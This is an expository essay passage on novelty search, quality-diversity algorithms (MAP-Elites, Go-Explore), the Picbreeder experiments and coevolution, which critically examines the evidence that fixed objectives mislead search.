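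Suppose a corridor runs east from the start at (0, 0) and ends at a wall just short of the exit at (10, 0). The only way around the wall is a side passage leading north from (3, 0). Five robots have run, the archive is empty, and *k* is 2.

| Robot | Stopped at | Distance to exit | Two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 0) | 3.0 | 1 and 2 away | 1.5 |
| B | (8, 0) | 2.0 | 1 and 1 away | 1.0 |
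| C | (9, 0) | 1.0 | 1 and 2 away | 1.5 |
| D | (3, 0) | 7.0 | 3 and 4 away | 3.5 |
| E | (3, 3) | 7.6 | 3 and 5 away | 4.0 |

A score for closeness to the exit ranks C first and E last, although E is the only robot that has entered the side passage. A novelty score ranks E first. With a novelty threshold of 3, D and E enter the archive. A later robot that stops where E did then scores only 1.5 for novelty, while one that gets as far as (3, 7) scores 5.5. Reaching a place scores lower once robots have been there, so the search shifts toward new places.

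Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours, squared distances and a population of 250. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, explain that the program raises the threshold for entering the archive when too many candidates get in and lowers it when too few do. The program also has to check whether any robot has reached the exit, because novelty doesn't measure success.

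Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, while novelty depends on where the search has already been and constantly changes. Novelty is still a fitness function, since it decides which candidates reproduce, and like any other fitness function it can suit a task well or badly.

### Two mazes

Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. In the medium maze, a robot has to weave through a difficult passage to get closer to the exit than the dead ends allow. In the hard maze, it first has to move well away from the exit. They ran NEAT 40 times on each maze with each of three scores: novelty, closeness to the exit at the end of the trial, and a random number.

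| Score | Medium maze solved | Average trials to solve it | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

A later passage in the same paper gives 4 successes for closeness in the hard maze, which makes no difference to the comparison.

In the hard maze, selecting robots by their closeness score worked no better than selecting them at random, and novelty search was far more reliable than either. In the medium maze, which also had deceptive dead ends, selecting by closeness solved the maze in every run, compared with about half of runs for random selection, though novelty search solved it faster.

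Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, repeated the comparison with a simpler search method that changes only the weights of a fixed-size network. Selecting for closeness to the exit solved the hard maze in none of 50 runs, while selecting for novelty solved it in 23. So the closeness score fails even without NEAT. Novelty search's near-perfect record may depend on NEAT, but the robots in this study also had different sensors and movements, which could explain the lower success rate.

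For a third score, they scattered small rewards at random over the maze and gave each one only to the first robot that collected it. This solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs, without an archive or any measure of distance between behaviours. Like novelty, it rewarded robots for reaching new places, regardless of where the exit was.

### A two-legged robot

In Lehman and Stanley's second task, a simulated robot with two legs and no upper body had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible, and a trial ended early if it fell. Its network's only inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. The ordinary fitness function was the square of the distance travelled. For novelty search, the behaviour description was the robot's position after each second, 30 numbers in all.

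Over 50 runs of each method, the best robot from each run walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance score. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance score. Results varied much more with novelty search, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04, so comparing only the longest walks overstates its typical advantage. More than 40 percent of the distance-scored runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 percent of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait.

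Novelty was more closely tied to the goal here than in the mazes. If a robot fell, the program recorded the place where it fell as its position for the remaining seconds. Robots that fell early could therefore differ only within a small area around the start, and the easiest way to do something new was to stay upright longer. Lehman and Stanley also squared each coordinate of the robot's displacement, to match the fitness function. On that scale, stopping points 3 and 4 metres away in the same direction are 7 units apart, while the start and a point 1 metre away are only 1 unit apart. Robots that walked far therefore counted as more different from one another than robots that stayed near the start, so the novelty measure favoured distance even though it didn't reward it directly.

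Novelty search also had more information than the distance score, because it used the robot's position at every second rather than only its final position. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the timing to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but part of novelty search's advantage may still come from the extra information.

### Mazes of increasing difficulty

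If ambitious goals are harder to score, the closeness score should become less useful as mazes get harder. In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 squares, with four mazes for each length. They evolved small programs that could turn, move forward, and check whether a wall was ahead or the exit was roughly ahead. They ran each method ten times on each maze.

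Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than selecting for closeness to the exit or selecting at random. It also gained more from extra generations. But all three methods did worse as routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80 squares.

This only partly supports the claim about ambition. Random selection also did worse on longer routes, so the closeness score's worse results there don't show that it became more misleading. A shrinking lead over random selection would be better evidence. Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search scales better to complex mazes, but the statistical test they cite compares the heights of the fitted lines, not their slopes. It shows that novelty search did better overall, but not whether its success fell more slowly.

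They conclude that, beyond some level of difficulty, trying to reach one specific goal from a random start may be futile with any of these methods.

### Was the objective at fault?

Lehman and Stanley blame the pursuit of the objective, but they measured closeness to the exit only in a straight line. Another measure is the length of the shortest route through the corridors. In the example above, C is 1 unit from the exit in a straight line, but it has to go back 6 units to the side passage before it can make progress. Measuring along the route correctly puts E ahead of C. The objective is still to reach the exit, but the dead end no longer traps the search.

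Lehman and Stanley don't report a run with this score, and it might not solve the maze every time, because small changes to a network's weights can change its behaviour erratically. It also requires a map and a program that finds the shortest route. These are easy to provide for a maze, but nobody has a map of the intermediate gaits of a walking robot. Kistemaker and Whiteson say that rewarding intermediate solutions in this way is feasible only with strong prior knowledge. The maze result therefore shows that an obvious measure of closeness can fail badly, and that a designer who can't write a better measure may be better off dropping the obvious one.

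Another of Lehman and Stanley's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of pursuing the goal. They ran novelty search on the hard maze with the fitness score itself as the behaviour description, so a robot was rewarded for finishing at a new distance from the exit, near or far. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Ordinary search used exactly the same information and succeeded 3 or 4 times, so the improvement must have come from no longer maximising the score. But novelty search succeeded 39 times when it used the robot's coordinates, so most of its advantage over ordinary search also depended on a better description of what the robots did.

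### What the behaviour description has to contain

The distance to the exit is a poor description because it is the same for all robots on a circle around the exit, even those in different parts of the maze. A description can leave out detail and still work. Lehman and Stanley laid grids of 24 different sizes over the hard maze and recorded only the square in which each robot stopped. Of 960 runs, all but four solved the maze within 500,000 trials. Even a grid of four squares worked. The worst grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as recording exact coordinates. A coarse grid groups together only robots that stop near each other, so it can still separate the main parts of the maze.

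The maze also helped novelty search by limiting what robots could do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, novelty search solved it in 5 of 100 runs and search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside the maze, a robot could count as novel by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors.

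Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) offer an explanation that fits this result in *Novelty search*. They argue that in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the set of all possible descriptions. This is very different from choosing network weights at random, since most random networks hit a wall or spin on the spot. But it also means that finding a particular behaviour takes longer in a larger space. If the robots can stop at 1,000 distinguishable places and one of them is the exit, uniform sampling finds the exit about once in 1,000 trials. If missing walls add 99,000 places outside, it takes about 100,000 trials.

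Kistemaker and Whiteson tested what makes a good description. They used an artificial task in which a search had to get from one corner of a 100-by-100 grid to the opposite corner. Each candidate consisted of four points on the grid, but only the first counted. They varied the description and allowed each of 70 runs up to 2 million tries.

| Behaviour description | Result |
|---|---|
| The point that counts | 63,440 tries on average |
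| The same, with mirror-image places on either side of the direct route treated as one | 27,427 tries on average |
| The same, with places near the start treated as identical to places near the goal | 6 of 70 runs succeeded |
| The point that counts and two irrelevant points | 49 of 70 runs succeeded |
| The point that counts and three irrelevant points | 41 of 70 runs succeeded |

The second and third descriptions distinguish the same number of behaviours. The second merges places from which a candidate has equal chances of reaching the goal, so the search avoids exploring both. The third makes the goal look the same as the starting point, so reaching the goal no longer counts as new. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a good description should merge candidates only if their descendants have similar prospects.

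They admit that a designer can't calculate those prospects for a real task without in effect solving it. Intuition isn't always reliable either. They compared using only the robot's final position with using a list of eight positions along its path. The final position alone worked better in the medium maze and made no difference in the hard maze. They did not expect it to do much worse in a star-shaped maze with narrow corridors, but it did.

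Novelty search therefore also needs knowledge of the task, but less than a good fitness function does. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it. For the maze, the designer only needs to know that location matters, whereas a score based on the shortest route requires knowing which locations are better. This difference is especially useful when the designer has a good idea of the relevant features but no idea of the route.

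### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

*Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) points out that novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it finds. Once a robot walks, novelty search favours better walking only if it is also new, whereas a score for the objective would favour it regardless. Lehman and Stanley suggest finding rough solutions with novelty search and then improving them with an objective function.

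Another option is to add novelty and fitness together, but this can discard useful candidates. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, give an example with four candidates whose behaviour is a single number. The program rescales novelty and fitness to run from 0 to 1, adds them and drops the candidate with the lowest total. With *k* = 2, the totals are:

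| Candidate | Behaviour | Fitness | Total | Total if D moves to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | **0.83** |
| B | 10 | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 11 | 10 | **0.91** | 0.99 |
| D | 21 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first the program drops C, which is almost a copy of B. If D becomes slightly more unusual, the program drops A instead and loses the only candidate at that end of the range, even though A hasn't changed.

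Quality-diversity search looks for good candidates of many different kinds. One version, novelty search with local competition, also drops A in this example. The most popular version, MAP-Elites, avoids the problem because a new candidate can replace only one that behaves similarly. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced it in 2015. The designer divides the behaviour space into cells, and the program:

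1. creates some random candidates and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour;
2. picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate in it;
3. scores the copy and finds the cell that matches its behaviour;
4. stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the candidate already there;
5. repeats from step 2.

Novelty search uses its archive mainly to record where the search has been, while MAP-Elites uses its archive as the population, so any stored candidate can become a parent at any time. For a walking robot, each cell in the archive might represent a different pattern of how much of the time each leg touches the ground. The finished archive holds a good gait for each pattern, which is useful if a leg breaks and the robot needs a gait that relies on the others.

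The lock with 100 switches shows how this can overcome a deceptive score. If the score is the number of switches that are off, with the top score for an open lock, ordinary evolutionary search ends up with every switch off and needs about 10^200 tries to escape. MAP-Elites can use the number of switches that are on as the behaviour description, as *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) does in its mathematical analysis. This gives 101 cells, from 0 switches on to 100. A setting with 51 switches on scores worse than one with 50, but the two are in different cells, so MAP-Elites keeps both and can move up one cell at a time. Climbing the smooth hill took at most about 1,217 tries. MAP-Elites picks the leading cell at least once in 101 tries on average, so it needs at most about 101 × 1,217, or 123,000, tries.

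The designer had to know that the number of switches turned on matters, but not whether more or fewer is better. If the lock opened only with a particular 50 switches on and the rest off, describing settings by that number would be almost useless, because about 10^29 settings have 50 switches on and they would all compete for one cell.

The description also has to be short, because dividing each of the walking robot's 30 numbers into ten ranges would produce 10^30 cells, far too many to fill. Later versions of MAP-Elites limit the number of cells.

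### When the cells provably help

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary search with the same population size and random changes. In the ordinary search, a new candidate replaces the worst member of the whole population if it scores higher. Any difference in the results must therefore come from MAP-Elites' use of cells.

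One of their examples, with numbers filled in, is a town with 35 road junctions west of a river and 65 east of it. A separate road joins each western junction to each eastern one. The task is to put cameras at up to 35 junctions so that they watch as many roads as possible. The best solution is to put a camera at every western junction, which covers all 35 × 65 = 2,275 roads. If all 35 cameras were in the east, they would cover only 35 × 35 = 1,225.

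That second arrangement is a local optimum. Moving one camera from east to west reduces the total to 1,221, and the program can improve the total only by moving at least six cameras at once. If it changes each junction with probability 1/100, finding such an improvement takes about 900 billion tries.

MAP-Elites can use the number of cameras as the behaviour description. It then keeps the best arrangement for each number, including small arrangements that watch few roads, and these serve as stepping stones. The best single camera is in the west, the best pair adds another western camera, and so on up to 35 cameras.

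The general proof follows the same path. Let *n* be the number of available items and *k* the number that a solution may use. In problems with diminishing returns, where an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, some item always closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After *k* additions, the score is at least

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63 percent

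of the best. To make one such addition, the program has to pick the right cell, with probability at least 1/(*n* + 1), and then change exactly the right item, with probability at least 1/(*en*). That takes at most *en*(*n* + 1) tries on average. For 100 junctions and 35 cameras, all the additions and the initial search for the empty arrangement take at most about 1.1 million tries.

Qian and colleagues also proved that when the task is to cover *m* elements with a collection of sets of the lowest total weight, MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum, or about 5.6 times for 100 elements. For both kinds of problem, they constructed cases in which the ordinary search needs exponential time on average to get past a poor solution.

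However, an ordinary search would rarely get stuck in the camera example. If it places 35 cameras at random, about 12 will be in the west, and once three are there, every further move west helps. The proof considers a run in which one starting arrangement is at the local optimum, the other 100 all use too many cameras, and copies of the first then fill the population. With 100 junctions, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^90. But as the town grows, the time needed to escape grows faster than the chance of getting stuck shrinks, so these rare runs eventually dominate the average time. The theorems show that MAP-Elites has a guarantee that ordinary search lacks, but not that it usually performs better.

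Many ambitious tasks also fail to meet the condition of diminishing returns. Qian and colleagues use a number γ between 0 and 1 to measure how closely a problem meets it, and their guarantee becomes 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best score, which is 39 percent at γ = 0.5. If a score rewards only a complete EQU program, no instruction adds to the score until the last one completes the program, so γ is 0 and the guarantee is zero.

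### Go-Explore

Go-Explore applies a similar archive to video games in which rewards are rare. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced it in 2019. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player has to climb ladders, avoid an enemy and reach a key before scoring any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so a learner that relies on the score faces a plateau.

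Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse image and treats matching images as one cell. It stores the best route found so far to each cell. It then picks a cell, restores the game to that point, and tries random actions from there. Restoring the game saves it from having to repeat a long, difficult sequence by luck before exploring further. In a second phase, it trains a neural network to reproduce the best sequences reliably when the game includes some randomness.

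With these coarse images, which required little knowledge of the game, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost four times the previous best result. The researchers also tried a better behaviour description, which defined the cells by features they knew to be important, such as the player's position, the room and the number of keys held. This raised the average about fifteenfold, to over 650,000.

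## Picbreeder images that could not be evolved on purpose

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both need a designer to describe behaviour in numbers. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, relied on people's taste instead. It showed each visitor 15 abstract images. The visitor picked one or more, and the program filled the screen with their mutated offspring. Visitors could publish the results, and others could "branch", or continue breeding, from a published image. The site as a whole had no target, but its users produced recognisable butterflies, cars, apples and dolphins.

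A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network draws each image. It takes a pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's brightness. Its nodes use a mix of mathematical functions. A sine function produces stripes. A Gaussian function, the bell curve, gives the same value for *x* and −*x*, so a network that passes *x* through one draws matching left and right halves, and nodes added later can build on that symmetry. NEAT evolves the networks, starting with small ones and adding nodes and connections over the generations.

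One of the site's best-known images, the Skull, took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, show some of its ancestors, which look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, add that left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and that an image with eyes and a mouth came before anything that looked like a skull. Nothing in the early ancestors suggested a skull, but the image with eyes and a mouth was already fairly close to one.

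### The same software with a target

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the software could find such images again if they became its objective. They took six images from the site as targets and replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that measured how closely each candidate matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs per target, each for up to 30,000 generations.

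| Target | Successful runs | Average generations (original) | Average connections (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | none (5) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | none (90) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | none (74) | none (57) |

A full run tried about 4.5 million images, while the line of descent that produced the Skull involved only about 1,100. The software had already produced the Skull, so Woolley and Stanley conclude that setting the objective caused the failure.

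They expected readers to blame the fitness function. For each image, the program recorded the brightness of 128 × 128 pixels and the differences between neighbouring pixels. If a value is *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the mismatch is

*d* = 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|).

The program averages *d* over all the values to get *err*, and the fitness is

*f* = 1 − *err*².

A perfect copy scored 1, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley say this threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75 percent, but that fits their formula only if the square is left out. With the square, an image that was off by about 14 percent at every value would pass.

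As a check, the researchers gave the program the correct structure for the Simple image and let it evolve only the five weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, in a median of 135 generations. The formula can therefore be used to tune a small network, but this test doesn't show that it can guide the search for a structure.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better image comparison would make the images harder to evolve again. The Eye's ancestors look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would give them lower scores. In the one run that did find the Eye again, the intermediates looked like eyes from early on, and the search took 4,840 generations instead of the original 12.

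This is a good argument against expecting a search guided by a resemblance score to retrace the users' route. It doesn't show that every resemblance score fails equally, and the one used here is unusual because it rewards getting part of an image exactly right much more than getting all of it roughly right. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and two pixels are each wrong by 0.4. Their average mismatch under this formula is 0.86. If one pixel is perfect and the other is wrong by 0.8, the average falls to 0.49, although the total error is the same. Mean squared error, which is more common, would rate the second case as worse.

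### Why the networks were larger

The networks that succeeded had 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rewards small local improvements. Each improvement adds a little structure to fix one part of the picture, and the result is a patchwork. They consider this more worrying than the outright failures, because a researcher who looked only at the success rate would miss it.

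Much of the difference may be due to time, since the original Crescent had 12 generations in which to gain connections and the copies had thousands. Woolley and Stanley show the best networks from half of the runs, and all have between 15 and 34 connections, whatever the target. The networks that failed to draw the Skull had 22 to 29, about half as many as the original Skull. If objectives caused the extra structure, one would expect the hardest targets to produce the largest networks, but the sizes vary little between targets. A useful control would be to select parents at random for the same number of generations and count the connections.

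### Finding a skull and finding that skull

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after Picbreeder's users had found them. Each automated run had to match one particular picture, whereas users could have impressed people just as much with a different skull, a teapot or a frog. Suppose a million possible images are as striking as the Skull, all equally easy to reach, and users find 1,000 of them. The chance that they find any particular one is 1 in 1,000. Their success then shows that striking images are common enough to find, but it is little evidence of how to reach a chosen one.

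The figure of 74 generations also leaves out the breeding that did not lead to the Skull. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, use a record of 9,758 published images and report that people bred for slightly more than 20 generations per session on average. At 15 images a generation, users looked at roughly 3 million images to produce the collection. They had seen fewer when the Skull appeared partway through, but the total is much closer to the 4.5 million images in one automated run than to the 1,100 in the Skull's 74 generations.

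Woolley and Stanley partly concede the point. They say that evolving the Skull again from scratch would be "virtually impossible" even for a person, and that visitors who arrived with a particular image in mind often found the site frustrating. They take this as evidence that users had no special insight into how to reach a target. They also propose judging a search method by whether it regularly produces interesting things rather than by whether it can produce the same thing twice. They point out that natural evolution has never produced the same organism in two separate lineages.

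That standard is reasonable for a site that breeds pictures. But if people without a target couldn't find the Skull again either, its rarity could explain the failures just as well as the objective does. Showing that the objective did harm would require an untargeted search that reached the Skull more often than the targeted one, and Woolley and Stanley report no such search. The target probably helped with the Crescent, since an untargeted search would be unlikely to draw that exact crescent in more than half of its runs.

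Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, later found that quality-diversity search far outperforms objective-based search at matching images that users had evolved. This supports Woolley and Stanley's view that a search must keep candidates that don't yet resemble the target, and shows that a search with a target can do so.

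Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity*, argue that researchers should compare diversity-based methods with searches that pursue several objectives at once, rather than with the usual search that follows a single score. The 2011 fitness function would be easy to split up, because it averages tens of thousands of measurements into one number. A search that scored regions of the image separately could keep a candidate that drew one eye socket well and everything else badly.

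### What the choosers contributed

Human users also know things that the fitness function left out. They recognise faces in vague shapes, prefer symmetry, and can change their minds when an egg starts to look like a teapot. Picbreeder therefore had better judges than the automated runs, as well as no fixed target.

Earle and colleagues changed the judges. They rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as the users. In each of 2,000 sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro bred images for 20 generations and published one. The researchers gave it no target. In some versions they added personality prompts, such as a fondness for the colour of terracotta. Higher scores are better in both columns:

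| Who chose the images | Match to 1,824 everyday objects | Visual variety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 |

Removing the objective is not enough, because random choice has no objective either and it produced the fewest recognisable objects. The quality of the choices also matters. The model tended to publish dozens of slight variations on one form. People made bigger jumps, and one of their lineages went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

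Woolley and Stanley (2013) later applied human judgement to the two mazes from the novelty search experiments, in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. A person looked at the paths of 12 robots and selected the promising ones. They could then breed the selected robots once, run novelty search until it found enough new behaviours to fill the screen, or optimise for closeness to the exit. Six people who knew the field each evolved five solutions per maze.

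| Method in the hard maze | Average trials to a solution |
|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 7,481 |
| Score for progress along the correct route | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 33,320 |
| Score for straight-line closeness | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

People needed about 32 choices and under seven minutes on average. They could see the maze, but Woolley and Stanley argue that this doesn't explain their whole advantage, because the route score also contained the correct path and searches using it took over three times as many trials. In their view, people notice warning signs that would be hard to put into a formula, such as a robot making needless loops while going down the right corridor.

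The route score gave robots a point for each waypoint they passed and a fraction of a point for approaching the next, so it rewarded progress towards the exit throughout. It did about as well as novelty search in a maze where the straight-line score nearly always failed. The original maze experiments lacked this comparison. It suggests that the failures came from the straight-line measure rather than from pursuing the exit. The human participants also had an objective, since the researchers had asked them to solve the maze, but they had no fixed formula for how close they were to it.

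### Gradient descent draws the Skull

Kumar and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, later used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to reproduce the Skull. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it, rather than trying random changes. They kept the image as a fixed target and started from random weights. The trained network drew an effectively identical skull.

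This overturns the broadest claim made in 2011, that no image comparison, however good, can lead to such an image. Gradient descent reached the target by comparing images with it directly, without first drawing a crescent or a dish, so the users' stepping stones were not the only route. The network's structure mattered, though. Kumar and colleagues first converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with regular, fully connected layers. When they trained the original structure instead, gradient descent failed too.

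The trained network works very differently inside from the evolved one. Each node has one value per pixel, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetrical early on, and separate nodes correspond to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

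Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because parts that ought to be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. In the evolved network, changing certain single weights opens the skull's mouth or makes it wink. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tried distorted the image in a meaningless way. This difference could matter to a search that continued from either network, because it would find many other plausible skulls near the evolved network but mostly noise near the trained one.

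So the 2011 warning about the quality of successful solutions has held up better than the claim that targets are unreachable. The cause is still unclear because the two networks differ in more than whether they had an objective. The Picbreeder network grew from a tiny one through random mutation, with people choosing symmetrical ancestors, while the other had a fixed size and was trained by gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues list several of these explanations and suspect that open-ended search matters more than NEAT. They cite the larger networks of 2011, but those networks also had far more time to grow.

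Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to language models. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could add both, which they note could mean either that the model had unified its arithmetic or that it had merely seen more cases.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether gradient descent could produce a tidier network without giving up the target. Lehman and Stanley are again among the authors. A second network squeezes each node's picture down to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it, which is easier for a regular pattern than for a messy one. The main network learns to minimise

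image error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much tidiness counts. The researchers had to close some loopholes. The main network could have reduced the rebuilding error simply by making all its activity fainter, so they rescale every picture to the same strength first. The second network could have adapted to the messiest patterns, so it learns only from the parts of each picture that it already rebuilds best.

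When they trained a network on the Butterfly in this way, its nodes showed more regular patterns than those of a network trained on image error alone. Training by mean squared error without the extra term still produced a disorderly network, so the odd preference of the 2011 formula can't be the only reason for piecemeal solutions. Sheppard and colleagues say open-ended search may not be necessary for good organisation. The evidence from the Butterfly is visual, but they also trained a language-model-style network on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers start again at 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. With the extra term, the network needed about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps to learn to solve problems it hadn't seen.

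This further weakens the case against objectives, because the researchers fixed the problem by adding a term for regularity to the objective function. But they knew to reward regularity partly because they had looked inside the networks that Picbreeder's untargeted search had produced.

### From pictures to science and society

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the argument to science funding, education and modern life in general. IEEE Spectrum's *Planning for greatness* (2016) traces their conclusion to their experience with Picbreeder. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest goals, where the next step is visible, but argue that an ambitious achievement becomes less likely once someone makes it an objective. They recommend following what is novel and interesting, and think funding by consensus closes off promising routes because people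 disagree about which ones are interesting.

Their favourite example is the vacuum tube. Early computers needed it, but someone who set out to build a computer centuries ago would not have started with research on electricity. FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, quote their hypothesis that almost nobody invented the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind.

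The book's argument is weakest where it moves from search programs to people. A fitness function with a bad measure of closeness discards every candidate that moves away from the goal, but people can work backwards from the goal, accept a temporary loss, or notice that their measure of progress is wrong. A comment on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* makes a similar point about the maze by suggesting A*, a standard route-finding method that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. Because A* keeps track of untried turnings, it can escape a dead end even if its estimate is only the straight-line distance. Woolley and Stanley answer that their maze is a metaphor for a search among controllers, not a route-planning problem. But that limits what the maze can show about people, who often do plan routes.

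The moon landing is an obvious counterexample. In the spirit of the book, kingcnut's *Review Essay* (2026) answers that by the 1960s engineers could break much of the task into problems they knew how to approach, which they could not have done in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a cannon. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If every planned success counts as modest because its steps turned out to be manageable, no success can count against the claim about ambitious goals. A fair test would have to classify projects as ambitious before anyone knew how they ended, and include unplanned explorations that led nowhere as well as those that led to computers.

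The history of the vacuum tube fits a narrower claim, that work toward one goal can provide a stepping stone to another. Kingcnut notes that engineers first used the tubes to detect radio signals, so they did have an objective, but it wasn't a computer. The builders of ENIAC, an early programmable computer, later used more than 18,000 of them. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident, and a team led by Howard Florey deliberately turned it into a usable drug. In slides from 2014, Stanley says that it is in your interest for others not to follow the path you think is right, because they will lay the stepping stones for your discoveries. That is a reason to fund people with many different goals, and none of them has to give up their own.

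## Opponents and environments that set the task

A formula for playing tennis well would be hard to write, but anyone can tell who won a match. Coevolution uses this by scoring candidates against other evolving candidates, as in the experiments where predators led prey to evolve swarming. If the opponents improve at about the same rate as the players, they also provide a series of suitably hard tests, so nobody has to plan one by hand. Biologists call this mutual improvement an arms race.

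Daniel Hillis showed in 1990 that evolving the tests along with the solutions can work. He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. When he tested them on random lists, most networks soon sorted most of the lists, so the tests no longer distinguished good networks from better ones. He then evolved the lists too, giving higher scores to those that the networks failed to sort. The best network this produced for 16 numbers needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best that people had designed.

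### A prediction game that can stall

Besides the fish experiment, Lehman and Stanley cite Ficici and Pollack's *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998) for the claim that ambitious goals are hard to put into a formula. The paper investigates when an arms race starts and when it stalls. In its game, generators output strings of 0s and 1s, and two populations of predictors, one "friendly" and one "hostile", guess the next digit. A generator does well if the friendly predictors guess its string correctly and the hostile ones don't.

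Ficici and Pollack chose this game because they could measure the complexity of a string and build both generators of known difficulty and predictors of known ability. That let them study learnability, or whether a learner at a given level can learn anything from a given task. The table shows the highest possible share of correct guesses for predictors with different amounts of memory.

| String, repeated endlessly | No memory | Remembers 1 digit | Remembers 2 digits |
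|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 01 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0011 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 00010111 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither the first string nor the last can rank these predictors, since the first is too easy and the last is too hard. A population without memory can learn from 01, because a predictor that evolves one digit of memory immediately scores higher. But the population can't learn from 0011 until some predictor gains two digits of memory at once.

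The two kinds of predictor are supposed to keep the strings between these extremes. If the friendly predictors remember two digits and the hostile ones only one, the best string is 0011. The hostile predictors are needed because a generator that always outputs 0 would otherwise already be perfect, and the friendly ones keep generators from jumping to strings that no predictor can follow. The race can still stall once both kinds remember two digits, because they then do equally well on every string and no generator has an advantage over another.

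Such a stall is called a mediocre stable state because the populations stop improving before either is very good. Ficici and Pollack found that subtle changes to the rules determined whether the game was open-ended, meaning it could keep producing new challenges.

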